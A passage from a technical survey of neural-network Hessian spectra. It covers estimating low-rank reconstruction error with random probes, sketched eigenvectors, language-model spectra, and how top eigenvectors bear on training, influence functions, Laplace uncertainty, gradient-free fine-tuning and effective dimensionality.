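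Subtracting T, the sum of the k squared eigenvalues found, from ‖Hv‖² gives an estimate of B, the squared norm that the approximation drops. This estimate is correct on average but can be too noisy to use. If v has independent standard normal entries, the variance of ‖Hv‖² is twice the sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvalues, so the outlier eigenvalues dominate it. A small B is then calculated as the difference between two large numbers, one of which is noisy.

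Applying H_k to the same probe v fixes this. ‖Hv − H_kv‖² has mean B, and its variance depends only on the dropped eigenvalues. For k = 10 and ten probes, the two methods compare as follows, where the second spectrum has a million eigenvalues, the i-th equal to 1/i.

| Spectrum | True B | Standard deviation, by subtraction | Standard deviation, directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 10 and 9,990 of 0.01 | 1.0 | 141 | 0.004 |
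| 1/i | 0.095 | 0.47 | 0.008 |

The whole procedure is short:

1. Compute the top k eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and add up the squared eigenvalues to get T.
2. Draw a random probe v with independent standard normal entries.
3. Compute Hv with one Hessian-vector product, and H_kv from the stored eigenvectors.
4. Average ‖Hv − H_kv‖² over about ten probes to get B.
5. The relative Frobenius error is √(B/(T + B)).

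A single run gives the error for every number of eigenvectors up to k, because the error with fewer eigenvectors can be found by moving the squares of the omitted eigenvalues from T to B. Once the top eigenvectors are available, comparing the error across network widths, which is missing from the literature, would take about ten more products per network.

Inaccurate eigenvectors bias B upward, because no rank-k matrix has a smaller error than the true H_k. Noise in the products usually raises B too, because squared errors add up instead of cancelling.

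H must also stay the same from one product to the next. Random image crops and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, both change it, so Papyan trained his networks without either. Fernandez and colleagues used only test images for the two datasets with randomly altered training images.

### Sketching a thousand eigenvectors

Each Lanczos step depends on the result of the previous one, so the products with H cannot run in parallel. The sketching method of Fernandez and colleagues multiplies H by many random vectors independently. H stretches the top eigenvector directions most, so the resulting vectors together nearly span the top eigenspace. The method turns them into perpendicular unit vectors, which form the columns of a matrix Q. It then estimates the small matrix QᵀHQ from further random measurements, some of which reuse earlier products, and computes its eigenvectors.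 Multiplying these by Q gives approximate eigenvectors of H.

They applied it to four networks:

| Training data | Parameters | Random vectors used to find Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced digit images | 7,030 | 355 |
| CIFAR-10 | 895,210 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,387,108 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | 11,689,512 | 1,500 |

Memory is the main obstacle to computing more eigenvectors or studying larger networks. For the largest network, 1,500 vectors in 32-bit precision take up about 70 gigabytes. For a model with 120 billion parameters, a single eigenvector would take up 480 gigabytes. Accuracy also falls sharply for the last of the 1,500 eigenvectors, whose indices are close to the number of random vectors.

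Fernandez and colleagues tested whether the top eigenvectors concentrate on large weights. They selected the k weights largest in magnitude and measured the average share of the top k eigenvectors' squared length that falls on them. For a random choice of weights, this overlap averages k/p. In the smallest network, where they could compute all the eigenvectors exactly, the sketched overlap closely followed the exact one at k = 350. This agreement supports the method for the eigenspace as a whole but doesn't test each eigenvector or the reconstruction error.

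The overlap was above chance in every network, and up to about 1,000 times chance in the ImageNet network, but it was still too small for large weights to be a good substitute for the eigenvectors. At k = 100, chance is about 0.0009%, so an overlap 1,000 times larger would be 0.9%, and more than 99% of the eigenvectors' squared length would lie on other weights.

Fernandez and colleagues also report that the effect becomes stronger in larger networks. This is partly because the overlap expected by chance falls as 1/p, so the same overlap is a larger multiple of chance. The ImageNet network was also early in training, with 17% accuracy after slightly less than one pass through the training data.

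### Spectra of language models

Meterez and colleagues have measured a language model's spectrum in the most detail so far. They trained the model on three billion tokens, with a vocabulary of 8,192. Measuring one spectrum took 1,200 Hessian-vector products on ten million tokens each, or 12 billion tokens in total. Each product takes two to three times as much computation as a gradient on the same tokens, so the measurement took roughly eight to twelve times as much computation as training the model.

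The spectrum often split into a head with about as many eigenvalues as there were tokens in the vocabulary, followed by a power-law tail. The head's eigenvectors lay mainly in the final layer, which scores each possible next token. This resembles the pattern of about one outlier per class in image networks, since a language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. But the head then has thousands of eigenvectors rather than a few. Storing 8,192 of them for this model would take 5.5 terabytes, and the 1,200 Ritz values could not separate them all.

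At the other extreme, Granziol and Juarev took ten Lanczos steps on OpenAI's model with 120 billion parameters. By the 1/m² rule, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1% of the largest, or 4% if negative eigenvalues halve the effective number of steps. Ten steps also produce only ten Ritz values, which can indicate the range of the spectrum but are too few to count outliers or trace the bulk.

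Ten steps can still show that large negative eigenvalues exist, because in exact arithmetic a Ritz value never lies outside the range of H's eigenvalues. A large negative Ritz value therefore proves that H has an eigenvalue at least as negative. This result is only as reliable as the Hessian-vector products used to compute it. Granziol and Juarev see no obvious signs of rounding error and consider their error analysis reassuring.

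Rounding of the weights may have affected the negative eigenvalues. A step of length 0.0001, spread evenly over 120 billion parameters, changes each weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly a sixth of the spacing between 32-bit numbers near 0.02. If the program adds such changes directly to the weights, rounding removes most of them. Repeating the run with larger steps would show whether the negative eigenvalues persist. In the smaller model, Meterez and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of H and H_o agreed, so H_f is unlikely to be large in those directions.

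No one appears to have published a curve of Frobenius error against k for a language model's full Hessian. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) reports how closely its approximation fits an exact Hessian at ranks from 1 to 16, but only for a two-layer network trained on artificial clusters. The approximation combines Kronecker products with an optional separate diagonal, so its rank is not a number of eigenvectors. For language models, the paper shows the approximation but no exact Hessian to compare it with.

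The data for a rough curve of error against k may already exist. The first Lanczos step from a random start gives p(α₁² + β₁²) as an estimate of ‖H‖². The eigenvalue curves of Meterez and colleagues also extend far enough into the tail that squaring and adding the values would give an approximate error for each k.

### Testing a block-diagonal approximation

Random probes can also test other approximations. Many methods treat the Hessian as block-diagonal, with one block per layer, which ignores curvature that links layers. Granziol and Juarev tested this assumption on a Qwen language model with 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each layer, they computed that layer's part of Hv twice, once with the full random vector v and once with v's entries for all other layers set to zero. If H were block-diagonal, the two results would be identical.

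They differed by 94% of the length of the full result on average, and their cosine similarity was only 0.31, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. These two figures are consistent. For a random probe, the contributions from inside and outside the layer should be nearly perpendicular, so the squared relative difference and the squared cosine should add up to about 1. Here they add up to 0.98. The squared cosine also implies that a layer's own block holds only about 10% of the squared norm in its rows, so a block-diagonal approximation would leave a Frobenius error of about 95%.

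A second test, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters fine-tuned to write code, gave a relative difference of 1.21 and a cosine of 0.004. The squares add up to 1.47, which should not happen with accurate products from one fixed matrix. Granziol and Juarev take the result as evidence of even stronger links between layers, but noise in the products is a more likely explanation, so the first test is the better evidence.

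### Data samples and kinks

Most measurements use a sample of the data, and the visible spectrum often changes little with sample size. Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change for Pythia-160M when they used 30 times as much data. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, even deep in the tail of the spectrum.

Smaller samples can still distort the reconstruction error. Suppose the invented Hessian is an average over examples whose Hessians each have squared norm 100,000. A sample of 1,000 examples adds about 99 to the expected squared norm. If this noise is spread over many directions, the ten outliers hardly change, but B rises from 1 to 100 and the error at k = 10 rises from 3.2% to 30%. With 100,000 examples, the error would be 4.5%. To remove this bias from an estimate of ‖H‖², one can multiply the same probe by the Hessians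 of two separate samples and take the inner product of the results. This works because the noise in the two samples is independent.

Automatic differentiation misses the curvature at the kinks of ReLU networks, as Arjevani warned, and more data does not recover it. Finite differences can detect this curvature, and he used them to check his calculations.

His example is the average of max(0, X − w) over a million samples, at w = 0. With a step of 0.01, there are about 8,000 kinks between the two points where the method computes the gradient, and the finite difference is accurate to about 1%. With a step of 10⁻⁷, there is usually no kink between the points, and the result is zero, the same as with automatic differentiation. For a ReLU network, the two ways of computing Hv can therefore measure different matrices, and the step size determines how much of the kinks' curvature the finite difference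 includes.

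## What a low-rank approximation can and cannot be used for

For the invented Hessian with 10,000 parameters, the approximation from the top ten eigenvectors has a Frobenius error of 3.2%. Its curvature along any unit direction is off by at most 0.01, while the largest curvature is 10. That is accurate enough for some purposes, such as finding the largest stable step size, 2/λ₁. But in calculations that divide by the eigenvalues or add up thousands of them, the dropped eigenvalues can determine most of the answer.

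### The gradient points along the top eigenvectors

If a few directions hold most of the curvature, training might happen mostly in those directions too. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured how much of the gradient lies in the space spanned by the Hessian's top K eigenvectors, where K is the number of classes. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, and a convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained on small random batches but measured on the whole training set. The fraction of the gradient's squared length in this space started small and soon rose to nearly 1.

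For a wider range of networks, they used a measure that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg. Late in training, its average ranged from 0.86 for networks with random labels to 0.99 for a small regression task. If the bulk eigenvalues were exactly zero, the top eigenspace's share of the gradient's squared norm would be at least the square of this cosine. That share would be at least 74% for a cosine of 0.86 and at least 92% for 0.96, a typical value for the digit classifiers. But the cosine is also 1 when the gradient lies along a single bulk eigenvector, so a high value is only indirect evidence that the gradient lies mostly in the top eigenspace.

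After about 100 steps, the top eigenspace also changed slowly, overlapping substantially with its later versions, while the space spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. The dimension of the top eigenspace depended on the labels. When Gur-Ari and colleagues relabelled the ten digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained. This relabelling separates the number of classes from the number of clusters in the data, which the experiments of Sagun and colleagues could not do.

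A gradient step with a small learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If nearly all of g lies in the Hessian's top eigenspace, a step using only that part of g should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning may happen mostly in this small subspace. They did not train a network on the projected gradient, and they warned that doing so might change the Hessian.

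### Training without the top eigenvectors

Song, Ahn and Yun ran that test in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024), using a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, each trained on 1,000 to 5,000 examples. They waited until the running average of the fraction of the gradient's length in the top eigenspace exceeded 95%. Then they switched to one of two modified methods, keeping either only the part of each update inside the top eigenspace or only the part outside it. They recomputed the eigenspace at every step.

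With only the top part, the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly, whereas with only the remaining part it fell as well as it did under ordinary SGD. Training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so both networks still had plenty to learn.

Both findings can hold because a steep direction produces a large gradient even when there is little to gain along it. Song and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

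L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), almost entirely along x. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.175 loss. The other 0.125 comes from y, and moving along x does not change it.

Full-batch gradient descent quickly brings x close to zero, after which the gradient points along y. In the SGD version, each step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy at random, and this noise keeps pushing x away from zero. With a step size of 0.0001 and y near 0.5, x fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The first-order reduction in loss along x then averages 0.013 per step, but the noise and curvature together raise the loss by the same amount. The reduction along y is only 0.000025 per step, but it accumulates. The argument from η‖g‖² fails because it leaves out the second-order increase in the loss.

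In real networks, the gradient's alignment with the top eigenspace also depended on noise. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent with a small step size, the gradient left the top eigenspace almost immediately, and it returned when they switched back. At larger step sizes, the gradient also aligned with the top eigenspace under full-batch gradient descent, because training oscillated across the steep directions at the edge of stability. Training with only the part of the gradient in the top eigenspace failed in that case too.

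This limits how one can use top eigenvectors to speed up training. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested a form of Newton's method that divides the top part of the gradient by its curvature and drops the rest. In the two-variable example, this method reaches x = 0 in one step but then stays at a loss of 0.125, because it never changes y. Dividing the rest of the gradient by 2 instead of dropping it would halve y at every step.

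The top directions contribute little to lowering the loss, but removing them can make training unstable. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, trained networks without these directions from the start. For a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, removing ten directions at a step size of 0.01 gave a test accuracy of about 39%, compared with 39.7% for SGD. Removing 20 directions at a step size of 0.1 gave only 20% to 33%, compared with 41% for SGD. The largest eigenvalues kept growing instead of levelling off, which made training unstable.

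Zakarin and Singh also found that, after early training, the top eigenspace held most of the Hessian's squared Frobenius norm. The same few directions can therefore reconstruct the Hessian well even when training only within them works poorly.

Training can work in other small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) restricted training to about 1,000 directions, chosen using the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. This barely increased the final test loss. These directions depend on the whole course of training, whereas Hessian eigenvectors describe the curvature at a single point.

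### Dividing by the curvature

The smallest eigenvalues of a matrix become the largest eigenvalues of its inverse. To keep them from dominating completely, practitioners usually add a positive constant ε, called the damping, to every eigenvalue before inverting. The damped inverse (H + εI)⁻¹ multiplies a vector's component along each eigenvector by 1/(λ + ε), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of H.

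One can build a damped inverse from the top eigenvectors in two ways. The first adds ε to every eigenvalue of H_k, where the bulk eigenvalues are set to zero. The second inverts only within the top eigenspace and returns zero outside it. The multipliers for the invented Hessian are as follows.

| Damping | Directions | True damped inverse | Bulk treated as zero | Top eigenvectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
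| 0.01 | 10 outliers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 9,990 bulk | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 outliers | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 9,990 bulk | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

With a damping of 0.01, both versions are off by 100% in the bulk, although the Frobenius error of H_k is only 3.2%. Raising the damping to 1 cuts the first version's error to 1% but leaves the second's at 100%. Treating a positive eigenvalue λ as zero overstates the damped inverse by a fraction λ/ε, where ε is the damping, so the first version is accurate when ε is much larger than every dropped eigenvalue.

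*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) derives a related bound for two matrices with the same eigenvectors. If both damped inverses are applied to the same vector, the results differ by at most the vector's length times the largest gap between their multipliers. H and H_k share their eigenvectors exactly, so the bound applies to them. If the bulk eigenvalues are set to zero, the largest gap here is 50 with a damping of 0.01 and 0.0099 with a damping of 1.

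The first version is also cheap, because it needs only the k stored eigenvectors:

(H_k + εI)⁻¹w = (1/ε) [w − Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + ε) (vᵢ·w) vᵢ]

Strong damping removes most of the curvature information. With ε = 1, the true inverse scales all 9,990 bulk directions by almost 1, so it differs from the identity mainly in the ten outlier directions.

Negative eigenvalues also cause a problem when damping nearly cancels them. For example, an eigenvalue of −0.009 with a damping of 0.01 gives a multiplier of 1/0.001 = 1,000. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) follows the standard practice of replacing H with the Gauss-Newton term H_o, which has no negative eigenvalues, and tunes the damping.

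### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example were missing, without retraining. At a minimum, the gradients of the N examples average to zero. Removing example z leaves a gradient of −(1/N)∇ℓ_z, and a Newton step to the new minimum moves the weights by (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ_z. The loss on a test example q then changes by about

(1/N) ∇ℓ_qᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z

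Along each eigenvector, this formula multiplies the components of the two gradients and divides by the eigenvalue. Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 along an outlier direction and 0.1 along a bulk direction. The outlier direction then accounts for 99% of each gradient's squared length. But with a damping of 0.01, it contributes only 0.1 to the influence before dividing by N, while the bulk direction contributes 0.5, or 83% of the total. With a damping of 1, the bulk direction's share falls to 10%.

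Approximations that use only the top eigenvectors have worked in some tests. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) builds one with Arnoldi iteration, a relative of the Lanczos algorithm. According to *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), the method computes a 200-dimensional space and keeps only the top eigenvectors within it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this success curious, because the top eigenvectors of H contribute least to its inverse. It also says that the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues performed worse. But in the original comparison, a retrieval test on a convolutional network, those eigenvectors did slightly better than the top ones when the method kept ten and no better when it kept 100. Finding them took about 50 times as long.

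*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) offers a justification for using the top eigenvectors. If some eigenvalues are exactly zero, H has no inverse, but one can hold the weights fixed in those directions and calculate the influence in the others. This is reasonable for exact zeros, but the top-eigenvector method also fixes the weights in directions with small positive eigenvalues, where the formula predicts the most movement. The method may still do well in a retrieval test, which checks only the order of the scores, because the order can stay the same despite large errors in their size.

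A stricter test of influence estimates is to retrain the model on random subsets of the data and compare the actual effects with the predicted ones, usually by rank correlation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates the influence calculation into parts with different levels of curvature and finds that the low-curvature parts are essential for good estimates.

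Iterative methods can lose these parts if they stop too early. A common one starts from zero and reduces the remaining error at each step, much like gradient descent. On the invented Hessian, with a damping of 0.01 and a step size of 0.09, it recovers 99.9% of the correct result along the outliers in three steps, but only 16% along the bulk after 100 steps and 83% after 1,000.

### What better curvature buys

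Large models need approximations that keep some information about the small eigenvalues. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces each layer's block of H_o with a Kronecker product of two small matrices. It relies on the same independence assumption as Wu and colleagues' decoupling conjecture and ignores curvature between layers. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the eigenvalues. Unlike H_k, both methods estimate the curvature along every direction in a layer, including the flat ones.

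Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC to speed up the iterative method, reducing the steps it needs from thousands to hundreds. On a convolutional network, the resulting estimates scored 0.6 when averaged over separately trained models, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC influence functions.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested a chain of increasingly rough approximations on small tanh networks, with 1,617 training images of digits and about 5,000 retrainings per setting. Better approximations generally gave better influence estimates. But a step that added little error could do much of the damage, as the results for a network with eight layers show:

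| Step in the chain | Share of error, 10 epochs | Share of lost score, 10 epochs | Share of error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H to H_o | 3.5% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| H_o to separate layer blocks | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The error here measures how far the approximate inverse is from undoing multiplication by H. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), dropping H_f caused 3.5% of the error but 72% of the lost score. After 1,000 epochs, dropping H_f mattered much less, as expected once the residuals are small. In the paper's tables, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the lost score, although the abstract attributes most of both the error and the lost score to that step.

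Hong and colleagues used no damping and inverted only eigenvalues above 0.0001 in absolute value. This gives a low-rank inverse whose rank is the numerical rank at that threshold. They did not vary the threshold, so it is unclear how many eigenvectors a good estimate needs.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type language models with and without sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. K-FAC performed best on all four constructions. TrackStar, which uses a block-diagonal matrix built from compressed gradients, performed best on facts. The method with no curvature correction, which corresponds to infinitely strong damping, was consistently the weakest.

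Even the best methods worked much better for some constructions than for others. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the target, compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a keyword search found perfectly. Unlike Hong and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC over K-FAC. They trained with only one random seed, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

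These results show that curvature helps, but neither comparison includes an approximation built from a few top eigenvectors. The most direct evidence against such an approximation is Wang and colleagues' finding that the low-curvature directions are essential.

### Uncertainty estimates

A Laplace approximation describes uncertainty about the weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. For a loss that is a negative log-probability, its covariance matrix is usually

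(N H_o + δI)⁻¹

where δ is one over the variance of the prior. This is the damped inverse with ε = δ/N, divided by N.

Suppose the invented Hessian is H_o for a network with 1,000 training examples, and the prior variance is 0.1. Then δ is 10 and ε is 0.01. The data reduce the variance to 0.0001 along each outlier direction and to 0.05 along each bulk direction. Treating the bulk eigenvalues as zero leaves the variance along each bulk direction at 0.1, twice the correct value. Using only the top eigenvectors sets the bulk variance to zero, which removes almost all the uncertainty.

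The effect on a prediction depends on the prediction's gradient. If the gradient again has a component of 1 along an outlier direction and 0.1 along a bulk direction, the variance of the prediction is 0.0006 to first order, but the top eigenvectors alone give 0.0001. The estimated standard deviation is then about 41% of the correct one, so the model looks more certain than it is. Treating the bulk curvature as zero instead overestimates the variance, which is the safer error.

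Treating the bulk eigenvalues as zero overstates the variance in those directions, and with the same prior, the error grows with more data because ε = δ/N shrinks. At 100,000 examples, the variance is overstated by a factor of 101. If the dropped directions are exactly flat, they should keep the prior variance, so treating their eigenvalues as zero is correct at any sample size.

The influence-function comparisons are relevant here because influence functions and uncertainty estimates both depend on a damped inverse. But the comparisons measure how well a method ranks training examples, and a method can rank them well while getting the size of the uncertainty wrong.

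### Fine-tuning without gradients

Gradient-free, or zeroth-order, fine-tuning adjusts a trained model using only values of its loss. This saves the memory that backpropagation needs. At each step, the method draws a vector z with independent standard normal entries and computes

s = [L(θ + μz) − L(θ − μz)] / 2μ

For small μ, this is the slope of the loss along z. The method then moves the weights by −ηsz. On average, this update equals a gradient step, but its squared length is about p times as large. A model with a billion parameters might therefore seem to need a billion times as many steps.

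The number of steps depends on how much the random part of the movement raises the loss. To second order, the expected change in the loss is

−η‖g‖² + ½η²(‖g‖² tr(H) + 2gᵀHg)

where tr(H) is the trace. An exact gradient step replaces the expression in brackets with gᵀHg, which is at most λ₁‖g‖². If H has no negative eigenvalues, the guaranteed progress per step is therefore smaller by a factor of tr(H)/λ₁ + 2. The ratio tr(H)/λ₁ is the nuclear rank, one of the effective ranks introduced earlier. Convergence results for gradient-free fine-tuning assume that the Hessian, or a matrix that bounds it from above, has a low effective rank of this kind wherever a step may land.

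For the invented Hessian, the ratio is 20, so the factor is 22 instead of roughly 10,000. But a small reconstruction error does not guarantee a small factor. If a million-parameter network has a Hessian with ten eigenvalues of 10 and the rest equal to 0.001, the Frobenius error at k = 10 is the same 3.2%, although the effective rank is 110.

If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i, the effective rank is only about 14 for a million parameters and 21 for a billion. The power-law measurements therefore make the assumption of low effective rank plausible, but they cover only the leading eigenvalues. In a model with a billion parameters, a bulk of eigenvalues each a millionth the size of the largest would add about 1,000 to the effective rank.

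When the language model OPT-1.3B learns to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a few singular values dominate the gradients of its individual weight matrices. This does not establish that the Hessian has low effective rank, because a gradient matrix can have low rank when the Hessian does not. For example, with the loss ½‖W − W*‖², where W* is a fixed target, the gradient W − W* can have rank one, but the Hessian is the identity, so its effective rank is the number of entries in W.

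The strongest support for the assumption that the Hessian has low effective rank during fine-tuning is indirect. Gradient-free fine-tuning works on models with billions of parameters in far fewer steps than they have parameters, which would be hard to explain if every direction were equally curved. Testing the assumption directly would require estimating the trace and the largest eigenvalue throughout fine-tuning. The trace can be estimated using only Hessian-vector products with random probes.

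### Counting effective parameters

The measure by Gull and MacKay described earlier, the sum of λ/(λ + ε) over the eigenvalues, is also called the effective dimensionality. In a Laplace approximation, each term is the fraction by which the data reduce the prior variance along the corresponding eigenvector.

For the invented Hessian, the top ten eigenvectors account for little of the total unless the damping is very strong:

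| Damping | Effective dimensionality | Contribution of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,005 | 10 |
| 1 | 108 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

With a damping of 1, treating the bulk eigenvalues as zero approximates the damped inverse to within 1% in every direction. The same approximation misses 92% of the effective dimensionality, because the 9,990 bulk eigenvalues contribute about 0.01 each, or 99 in total. The top ten eigenvalues contribute at most about half of the effective dimensionality, however strong the damping, because that is their share of the trace.

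One can sometimes predict the effective dimensionality without finding any eigenvalues. Picozzi did this for the output Fisher matrix of language models by replacing the eigenvalues in the sum with the list of token values described earlier. In five model families, the typical error on the normalised curve was 0.03 to 0.05. This matrix measures sensitivity to a model's internal state, so the result does not give the effective number of parameters.

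The volume of nearby weight settings with almost minimal loss shrinks roughly as a power of the allowed excess loss, and the learning coefficient described earlier is the exponent. By Muta and Imaizumi's theorem, this coefficient is at least half the Hessian's rank. Each eigenvalue that is certainly non-zero adds one half to the bound, so ten outliers guarantee a coefficient of at least 5. The top eigenvalues therefore give a lower bound on a model's complexity, but they can't be used to show that the model is simple.

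The bound can be lower than the coefficient, as it is for the loss x² + y⁴. At the origin, the second derivatives are 2 along x and 0 along y, so the Hessian has rank 1 and the bound is ½. To keep the loss below a small tolerance t, x must stay within about t^(1/2) of zero and y within about t^(1/4). The area of the allowed region is therefore proportional to t^(3/4), and the coefficient is the exponent, ¾.

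For the loss x² + y⁴, making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller shrinks the allowed region by a factor of 1,000. The factor would be only 100 if the loss did not depend on y, and 10,000 if the loss were x² + y². In this sense, y counts as half a parameter, although the Hessian's rank does not count it. The rank is a lower bound on this parameter count, and it is exact when the loss is constant along the flat directions, as it is for the network f = ab near a perfect fit to a target of 1.

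For the loss x² + y⁴, a rank-1 approximation reconstructs the Hessian at the origin exactly. The quadratic model built from it predicts that changing y does not affect the loss, but moving y from 0 to 1 raises the loss as much as moving x from 0 to 1.
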